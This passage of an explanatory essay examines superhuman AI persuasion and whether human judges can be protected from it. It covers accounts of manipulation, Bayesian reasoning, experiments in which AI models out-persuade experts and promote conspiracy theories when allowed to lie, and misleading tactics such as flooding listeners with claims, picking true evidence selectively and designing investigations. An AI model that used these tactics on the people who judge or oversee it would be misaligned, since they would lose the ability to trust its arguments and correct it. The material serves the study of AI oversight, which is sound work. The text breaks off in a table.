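# The kinds of argument a superintelligence could use, and whether human judges can be protected from them

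## Persuasion, manipulation and a speaker far abler than its audience

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, values or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. People have studied it since antiquity, mostly on the assumption that speaker and audience have roughly equal abilities. A barrister may be cleverer than a juror, but the juror can usually follow what the barrister says. Artificial intelligence puts that assumption in doubt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants, and many leading AI companies say they intend to build far more capable systems.

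Here, a persuader is a person or AI system trying to change someone's mind, and a listener is anyone the persuader addresses. A judge is a listener whose verdict decides something, such as which of two answers a laboratory accepts, or whether the laboratory keeps trusting the system that produced them.

### What anyone can know about a superintelligence's arguments

Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills as well as scientific creativity and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a ban, defines it similarly, as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,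 2026) sets a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people. The difference is large for persuasion, because a system that outperforms an organisation brings the equivalent of a research department, a polling firm and a team of speechwriters to a single conversation, rather than just the skill of a very good talker.

By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be capable of superhuman persuasion, meaning it could persuade clearly better than the best human persuaders on several important dimensions. It would not necessarily be able to convince everyone of everything. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

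If a system is much abler than we are, it is hard to see how anyone could say in advance what its arguments would look like. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, addresses this problem with an example from chess. A weak player who tries to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick whatever looks best to a weak player, and would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. But the weak player can still meaningfully believe that Kasparov is stronger, because that is a belief about who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport can be confident that they will get there without being able to predict any of the turns, provided she knows that the friend wants her to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

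Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a chess player who writes down, for every position, the probability of each move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. A second opponent then draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The player's forecasts for the two opponents are identical on every turn, but the player expects a much harder game from Deep Blue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably means that its search found something the player missed, while an unexpected move from the random opponent is probably a blunder.

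The analogy between chess and persuasion is useful but imperfect. Kasparov's goal is public, and a persuader's may not be. A persuader who aims at agreement succeeds when the listener agrees, whether or not the claim is true, so a brilliant and unexpected argument is mainly evidence of skill. Arbital also notes that the expectation of unpredictable play can fail in very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best move. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can beat a competent player, however clever they are. It is far from settled whether persuading people is more like chess, where greater ability continues to bring an advantage.

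We can still classify a superintelligence's arguments without predicting them because, even if the persuader is alien, its listeners are human and familiar to us. Any argument has to work on something already in the listener: what she believes, how much reasoning she can follow, what she feels, or what she stands to lose. We can sort arguments by which of these they act on. The list might have gaps, since people compiled it by watching other people persuade each other.

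### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Suppose a patient is undecided about an operation. Her surgeon could explain the outcomes and the reasons and let her decide. He could make up the outcomes. He could threaten to stop treating her pain unless she signs the consent form. Or he could sigh, look hurt, and remind her how much trouble he has gone to.

Rational persuasion offers the listener reasons and evidence that she can inspect and reject. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. Inventing outcomes is deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs. A threat is coercion, which works by forcibly restricting her options. A wounded sigh meant to sway her is neither a reason nor a threat, and most people would call it manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around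 or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and they count deception as a special case of it.

Researchers define persuasion and deception in different ways. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, separates persuasion, deception and coercion by what each acts on. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning; deception supplies false premises; coercion changes incentives by threatening and imposing costs. These definitions matter when a persuader says only true things but arranges them so that the listener will draw a false conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues' definition counts this as deception, because the persuader meant to cause a false belief, but under the definition in *Inter-Agent Influence* it looks like ordinary persuasion, because every input was true. An able persuader would have good reason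 to prefer this kind of influence, so anyone comparing studies of "deception" needs to check which definition each one uses.

The categories also mix in practice. *Inter-Agent Influence* gives the example of a threat that is more effective when it comes with a justification, because the justification helps the target rationalise giving in.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning at all, from outcome harm, the damage if the person then believes or does something against her own interest. The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with outcomes. It prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and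 behaviour shifted. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the shift, so counting them in a transcript is a poor way to judge how much people were influenced.

### Three accounts of manipulation, and what each misses

Manipulation is harder to define than coercion or rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most attempts under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

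Hardly anything people ordinarily call manipulation bypasses reason. The target of a guilt trip, for example, deliberates at length, often miserably. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason better fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without deliberating, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly never worked that well.

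Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more influential version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection, gaslighting and the exploitation of cognitive biases very well. The standard counterexample is a teenager nagging for a new phone, because the parent knows what the teenager wants and how the teenager is trying to get it. A defender can reply that a parent who knowingly gives in has either had no real choice, which is coercion, or has acted on a bad reason, which is a different failing. That reply is consistent, but it means that nagging, open peer pressure and blatant guilt trips no longer count as manipulation, which is a large concession.

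Defining manipulation instead as any influence by non-rational means would be too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, and dressing well for an interview is weak evidence of how someone usually dresses, but few people would call either manipulative.

The trickery account treats manipulation as a broader form of deception. In Robert Noggle's well-known 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. The manipulator might cause a false belief, draw attention to something less relevant, or provoke an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago does all three to Othello. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a counterexample in which Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm suits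 the situation, but he is still manipulating her.

The pressure account is meant to explain cases like Mark's. It places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, described a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but agrees to take it, because refusing would be awkward and might damage their relationship. Pure misdirection is a counterexample to the account, since Iago can manipulate Othello without pressuring him, just by getting him to focus on the wrong things. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most authors who favor the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

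Several philosophers have joined these accounts with an "or". The result covers the cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Klenk's own answer is that manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the listener. This account is attractive for machines because it doesn't require the manipulator to intend to trick anybody. A system rewarded in training for winning agreement by whatever method worked would seem to fit it, and we wouldn't first have to settle whether the system has intentions. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will work. For sorting tactics, the combined definition is good enough: manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that bypasses, tricks or pressures the listener.

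### When the argument is sound

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that a listener cannot rule out manipulation by checking the argument. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a lie in two months' time that is so egregious he doubts anyone would believe it. To prepare, he spends that time giving his target sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily verify, and he criticises other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie.

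Every argument he gave was sound. The target used her reason throughout, and it led her to true beliefs and good decisions. Gorin claims that if she later found his journal, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her the whole time. A manipulator cares whether a reason works, and good reasons often work better than bad ones.

The practical problem is the same whether the man was already manipulating her during the two months of good advice or only preparing to. By checking an argument, a judge can learn whether the conclusion follows, but not why the persuader chose to make that argument or how the trust it earns will be used later. Yet if she has to decide whether to trust the persuader, she would naturally rely on a record of sound arguments.

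### What a persuader can act on

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, gives the classic division of persuasion. It names three means that belong to the speaker's art: the character the speaker displays, the emotions the speech stirs in the audience, and the argument itself. Students still learn them as ethos, pathos and logos. Aristotle excluded witnesses, contracts and oaths from the art because a speaker finds and uses them but does not invent them.

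That division needs extending for a persuader of unusual ability. It has to include evidence again, because such a persuader could be extremely good at choosing and gathering it. Argument has to be split into what the listener is told and how much reasoning she can follow. The division also has to cover influence that works by changing the listener's circumstances. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic takes him in. He changed the police officers' minds about whether he was a suicide risk, but he got past the clinic's admitting officer by making refusal unworkable.

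| What the persuader acts on | A fair use | A foul use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Showing all the trial results | Showing only the favourable ones |
| Reasoning capacity | Explaining a proof step by step | Burying an error in a proof too long to check |
| Emotion and trust | Making a real danger vivid | Inducing guilt the listener has no cause to feel |
| Predictable habits of choice | Giving a risk as both survival and death rates | Giving only the rate that will tip the decision |
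| Incentives | Offering a fair price | Threatening harm |
| Values | Pointing out that two commitments conflict | Professing a shared faith to win votes |

The row does not decide whether an influence is manipulative, since each row has fair and unfair uses. One message can also fall into more than one row. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a patient to decline a treatment and truthfully tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, when he could have said that 90 percent do. The figure is evidence, but the choice of wording relies on people's tendency to judge the same risk differently depending on how someone states it.

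### How far evidence should move a listener

For evidence, unlike the other rows, there is an exact standard for how much a listener ought to change her mind. It is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. The prior is the probability she gives a claim before hearing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is one multiplication:

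posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the builder of a new bridge used bad concrete. An inspector then finds cracks of a kind that appears in 60 percent of bridges with bad concrete and 10 percent of bridges with good concrete. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the resident's prior odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a posterior probability of 40 percent. Equivalently, of 100 such bridges, 10 have bad concrete and 6 of those crack, while 90 have good concrete and 9 of those crack, so 6 of the 15 cracked bridges have bad concrete. The cracks are six times more likely if the concrete is bad, but the concrete is still more likely to be good than bad.

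A second test with the same ratio would raise her odds to 36 to 9, a probability of 80 percent, but only if the two results are independent given whether the concrete is bad. If the second inspector copied the first one's report, the second report has a ratio of 1 and she should stay at 40 percent.

The arithmetic is easy, but a persuader can influence the inputs. If someone convinces the resident that good concrete cracks in only 1 percent of bridges, the ratio becomes 60, and the same cracks raise her estimate to about 87 percent. She can inspect the cracks herself, but she has to take the 1 percent figure from someone else.

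## Persuading with more factual claims than a listener can check

The resident worried about the bridge had to take one figure on trust, the share of sound bridges that crack. An AI system can give a listener dozens of such figures in fifteen minutes, along with dates, names and study results, and the listener has no time to check most of them. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation is called its claim density. In experiments with present systems, claim density has been a better predictor of how far people's opinions move than almost anything else researchers have measured.

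In most of these experiments, a listener rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a persuader, and rates it again. The researchers compare these listeners with people who had a neutral chat or no chat, and report the average difference in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp means listeners ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the persuader's side than they otherwise would have been.

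### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released it in June 2026, then revised and retitled it in November.

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament that the team ran to find talented amateurs. The "elite debaters" had competed at world championship level. The professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To give the experts a good chance of winning, the team let them research their issues in advance, let the debaters practise on real listeners,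 and offered cash bonuses of £1,000.

The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policy proposals. Listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or to an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

In the first two experiments, AI moved listeners by an average of 13.9 pp compared with the control group. In the third, canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 pp, and AI moved them 5.9 pp more than that. There are two estimates of AI's lead over the elite debaters, and they are easy to confuse. The pooled estimate, 4.6 pp, comes from a single statistical model of all three attitude experiments, so it compares the debaters with AI conversations from experiments they weren't in. The within-study estimate, 6.0 pp, compares them only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. The second comparison is cleaner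 because those listeners were randomly assigned to a debater or an AI.

No individual human persuader did better than the AI. The humans also differed surprisingly little from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points in individual persuaders' effects within a group. We would expect a wider spread if a talent for argument mattered much in a 14-minute text chat with a stranger. The experiments are weaker evidence about persuasion face to face or between people who know each other, where a skilled human might have more ways to persuade.

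### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between elite debaters and the AI that had beaten them. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

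| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The coached debaters still lost to the unconstrained AI, but they tied with the constrained one. Coaching may have helped, but the uncoached debaters were in a different experiment, so the improvement from −6.0 to −4.1 pp doesn't reliably measure its effect.

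Limiting the AI's length was difficult because models told to write about 51 words tended to write more or fewer. The researchers therefore reset the target every day to bring the overall average to 51. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its target for the second half would be 41.

The tie suggests that AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from producing more text, faster. We can't tell whether length or speed mattered more, because the constraint changed both. The chat software may also have held the humans back. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, but a real campaign worker could do both.

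### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the extra text matters because of the claims in it. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Listeners rated the constrained AI's arguments almost 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

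Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasive effect better than the number of words did, which counts against the idea that listeners were simply impressed by long messages.

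The 89 percent figure describes group averages, in which individual differences mostly cancel out, so it is a poor guide to how any one person would respond. The researchers had also instructed every AI in the attitude experiments to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this effective, so it is less surprising that the AI's advantage consisted of information. But the pattern also held among the human persuaders, who had no such instruction. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

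Even if claims are what matters, the data can't show why. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities:

- Each extra claim adds a little persuasion of its own.
- More claims make it more likely that the listener meets the one argument she is most open to.
- Listeners treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The first could be rational. Suppose the resident again starts with a 10 percent chance that the concrete is bad, and hears 37 independent pieces of evidence, each 1.1 times as likely if the concrete is bad as if it is sound. Together they multiply her odds by about 34 and raise her probability to 79 percent. But if all 37 restate one inspector's report, and that report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, her probability should rise only to 11 percent. A listener in a fast-moving chat can rarely tell which situation she is in. And if she is just counting arguments,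 a persuader could convince her equally well with near-duplicates.

Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. This isn't very surprising, since 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves less than 25 seconds to read, check and reply to each one.

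### Model size, training and prompts

The idea that information drives AI persuasion came largely from an earlier and bigger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published it in December 2025, but the figures here come from the July preprint. The team had 19 language models talk with nearly 77,000 UK adults and argue for positions on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

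The researchers wanted to know what makes one model more persuasive than another. Size was an obvious candidate, since larger models are generally more capable. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasiveness. The effect was modest, and it was clearest among models that the researchers had given identical later training. Among models with the developers' own later training, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

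Post-training, which shapes how a model responds after it has learned to predict text, affected persuasiveness more than computing power did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points. The study's trend line predicts a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations barely helped. Using a reward model, a second AI trained to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, worked better. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp on average to the persuasive effect of open-source models. The effect of a small Llama model, which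 could run on a laptop, rose from about 6 to 9 pp, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The gains were much smaller for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made less difference.

Prompting mattered too. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that are well regarded in political psychology did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which appeals to listeners' own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out their views at length. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than 1 pp.

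Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. At that rate, cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 in the later study would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 pp, but the actual reduction was 4.2 pp. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it fits the later data, in which persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 10 to 20 claims added about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. A persuader that could make a thousand claims in a conversation might therefore gain much less than 0.3 pp from each.

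### More persuasive models were less accurate

In the "Levers" study, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o used the information prompt, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The reward model also increased persuasion and slightly lowered accuracy. Imitating successful conversations improved the models' accuracy without making them noticeably more persuasive.

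The evidence suggests that lies are not inherently more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. After they adjusted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not increase persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts may run out of ones it reliably knows and start producing weaker material, which would make falsehood a side effect of volume. That is somewhat reassuring about what persuades people, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell the good claims from the bad.

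### Changing minds and getting people to act

The effects described so far are all on opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether they carry over to behaviour. In two experiments, AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. AI conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

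The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Participants who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign.

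The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but with only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 conditions in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. A plausible reason for the difference is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already agrees doesn't need more facts, and may just need some encouragement to sign.

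So claim density probably matters most when the persuader needs the listener to believe something new, which is usually the case when a judge is deciding which of two answers is correct. It matters less when the persuader only wants the listener to do something she is already inclined to do. The fact-based approach still produced a lot of signatures.

In the fourth experiment against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers to get listeners to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Drawing on the petition results, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, rather than general facts about the issue. The AI raised donations by about 21p per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by about 7p. More people donated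 after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

This shows that AI's advantage isn't limited to survey answers, although giving away part of a £1 windfall costs very little. It doesn't show that claim density caused the advantage. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, from emotion to planning, but people who had been persuaded may just have thought well of whoever persuaded them.

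### What remains after several months

In September 2026 the same team contacted the listeners again. Among the 2,782 listeners from the attitude experiments who responded, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. When listeners got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

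The "Levers" study found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. The later follow-up suggests that most of this remainder is gone by ten months, though the two studies tested different models on different listeners.

The decay is also weak evidence against the worry that a rapid stream of long messages persuades by leaving the listener no time to think of objections. Psychologists have found that attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so if this were how the AI persuaded people, its effects should have faded faster than the humans' did. Instead, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans'. The evidence is weak because both remainders are small and the human one could be zero.

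Whether a remaining effect of 2 percentage points matters depends largely on how often people have such conversations. Researchers paid the participants to take part, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nobody has yet found comparable influence outside experiments. The experiments also tested only single conversations, so they don't show how talking to the same persuader every day would affect someone.

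### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

For a while, the evidence suggested that AI persuasion could make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Earlier attempts had mostly failed. An AI model could respond within seconds with evidence relevant to the particular version of a theory that someone held, which even an experienced human debunker would struggle to do.

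Follow-up work indicated that the evidence itself reduced people's conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on seeing a machine as a neutral authority.

But an AI may not need facts to persuade people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when few facts had been established. Conversations with an AI still reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points out of 100 in each case, compared with an irrelevant conversation.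 They also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and arguing for withholding judgement.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie in the first two experiments and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. In the fourth, they again permitted invented evidence but used newer models.

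| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was allowed to lie, debunking a theory did not consistently change belief more, on average, than promoting one. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. Yet people in the first experiment rated the AI that promoted a theory as giving stronger arguments and more new information than the AI that debunked one. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 was an exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

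These participants were undecided to begin with, so the results don't show that an AI could convert a firm sceptic.

### Whether facts favour the truth

The experiments give some evidence that true conclusions win simply because there are more good arguments for them, but this evidence is weaker than the truthful GPT-4o's results first suggest.

When Costello and colleagues told the model to be truthful, its success at promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its success at debunking them hardly changed. Part of that drop occurred because the model didn't really try to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Among only the conversations in which the model would have complied either way, debunking was still more effective, but by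 about 3 points instead of more than 6, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

This suggests that the advantage came mainly from limits on the persuader, with little help from listeners' scrutiny. Listeners couldn't tell which claims were false, so a persuader free to invent evidence could make a false theory look about as well supported as its refutation. Requiring the persuader to stick to the truth can still take away some of its best arguments for a false conclusion, even if listeners wouldn't have caught it lying.

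Other results also suggested an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard a debunking moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard a theory promoted. Promotion more often produced small shifts, as if people had decided that the theory might have some merit. In the fourth experiment, debunking cut the share of people who said they would post in favour of the theory on social media by about 24 percentage points, while promotion had little effect. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake than when they are privately deciding what to believe.

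Corrections worked well too. After the AI had promoted a theory in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came immediately and from someone who knew what the first AI had said and could identify the false parts. A judge listening to a superintelligence might have nobody who could identify its false claims for her.

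The truthful GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It sometimes broke the rule, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, since belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. It could present suggestive facts without their context, or put two true statements side by side so that they implied a false one. Correcting individual claims wouldn't help much against these tactics, since there may be no false claim to correct.

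AISI suggests that models become inaccurate when they run out of facts. If so, a superintelligence could keep up a high claim density for longer without saying anything false, because it would know far more. But it would have many more true facts to choose from when arguing for a false conclusion, and the experiments give little reason to think that listeners would notice which ones it had left out.

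## Choosing which true evidence to show

A persuader can mislead people without saying anything false, most simply by reporting the facts that help his case and leaving out the rest. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* calls such a person a clever arguer. In the essay's example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. The arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. He writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then lists above it every sign that points to B.

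His conclusion is almost no evidence about the diamond, because he would have written the opposite if the other owner had bid more. But the blue stamp is really there. A buyer who can't inspect the boxes has to work out how much evidence his true statements provide.

### What a hand-picked fact is worth

Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, reduces the problem to a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

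| How the speaker chose | What the listener learns | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | Three ordinary flips all came up heads | 89% |
| Mentions three heads whenever there are three to mention | At least three of the ten flips came up heads | 59% |
| Mentions every head | Three flips came up heads and seven came up tails | 6% |

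Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads than if it favours tails, so three ordinary heads have a likelihood ratio of 8. If the speaker mentions every head, the other seven tosses must be tails, and the ratio is 1/16. In the middle case, a coin that favours heads would produce at least three of them 99.7 percent of the time, and a coin that favours tails would do so 70 percent of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.4.

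The middle row shows how a persuader would behave. If he had thirty flips to choose from, then more than 99.9 percent of the time he would have three heads to show, whichever coin was used, so the listener's estimate should stay close to 50 percent. A persuader's best few facts should therefore count for less the more he knows.

Yudkowsky warns against using the possibility of selective evidence as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows both sides of a dispute has no reason to imagine further evidence for her own side each time an opponent speaks. Selective evidence is most dangerous to someone who is hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. Courts deal with this by hearing opposing advocates, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. This works less well when a question has many possible answers and nobody is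 arguing for the right one.

Picking the right facts can also be hard. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some selection from a list of facts would push a listener's belief above a threshold. Anyone can quickly check a proposed selection, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because one fact can change the significance of another. A suspect's fingerprints on a till look damning until we learn that he worked there. Some cases are easy, like the coin, where the persuader just mentions heads. In the hard ones, a persuader with much more reasoning power has an advantage over a listener who can follow the finished argument but couldn't have assembled the opposite one. She also takes the facts at face value when she checks the argument, so her check doesn't reveal what the persuader left out.

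Selection can help the listener, since nobody has time to hear everything. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that persuaders and listeners can both gain from it, depending partly on whether the persuaders compete and whether the listeners are wary.

### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

A persuader can influence which facts anyone discovers, instead of hiding facts. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, lists this separately from misleading selections of known facts. The standard theory is Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They wanted to know whether a persuader could gain anything from a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

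In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both initially put that probability at 30 percent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30 percent chance of guilt is below her threshold. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. His best option is a less accurate test, which comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones.

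| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Probability of guilt |
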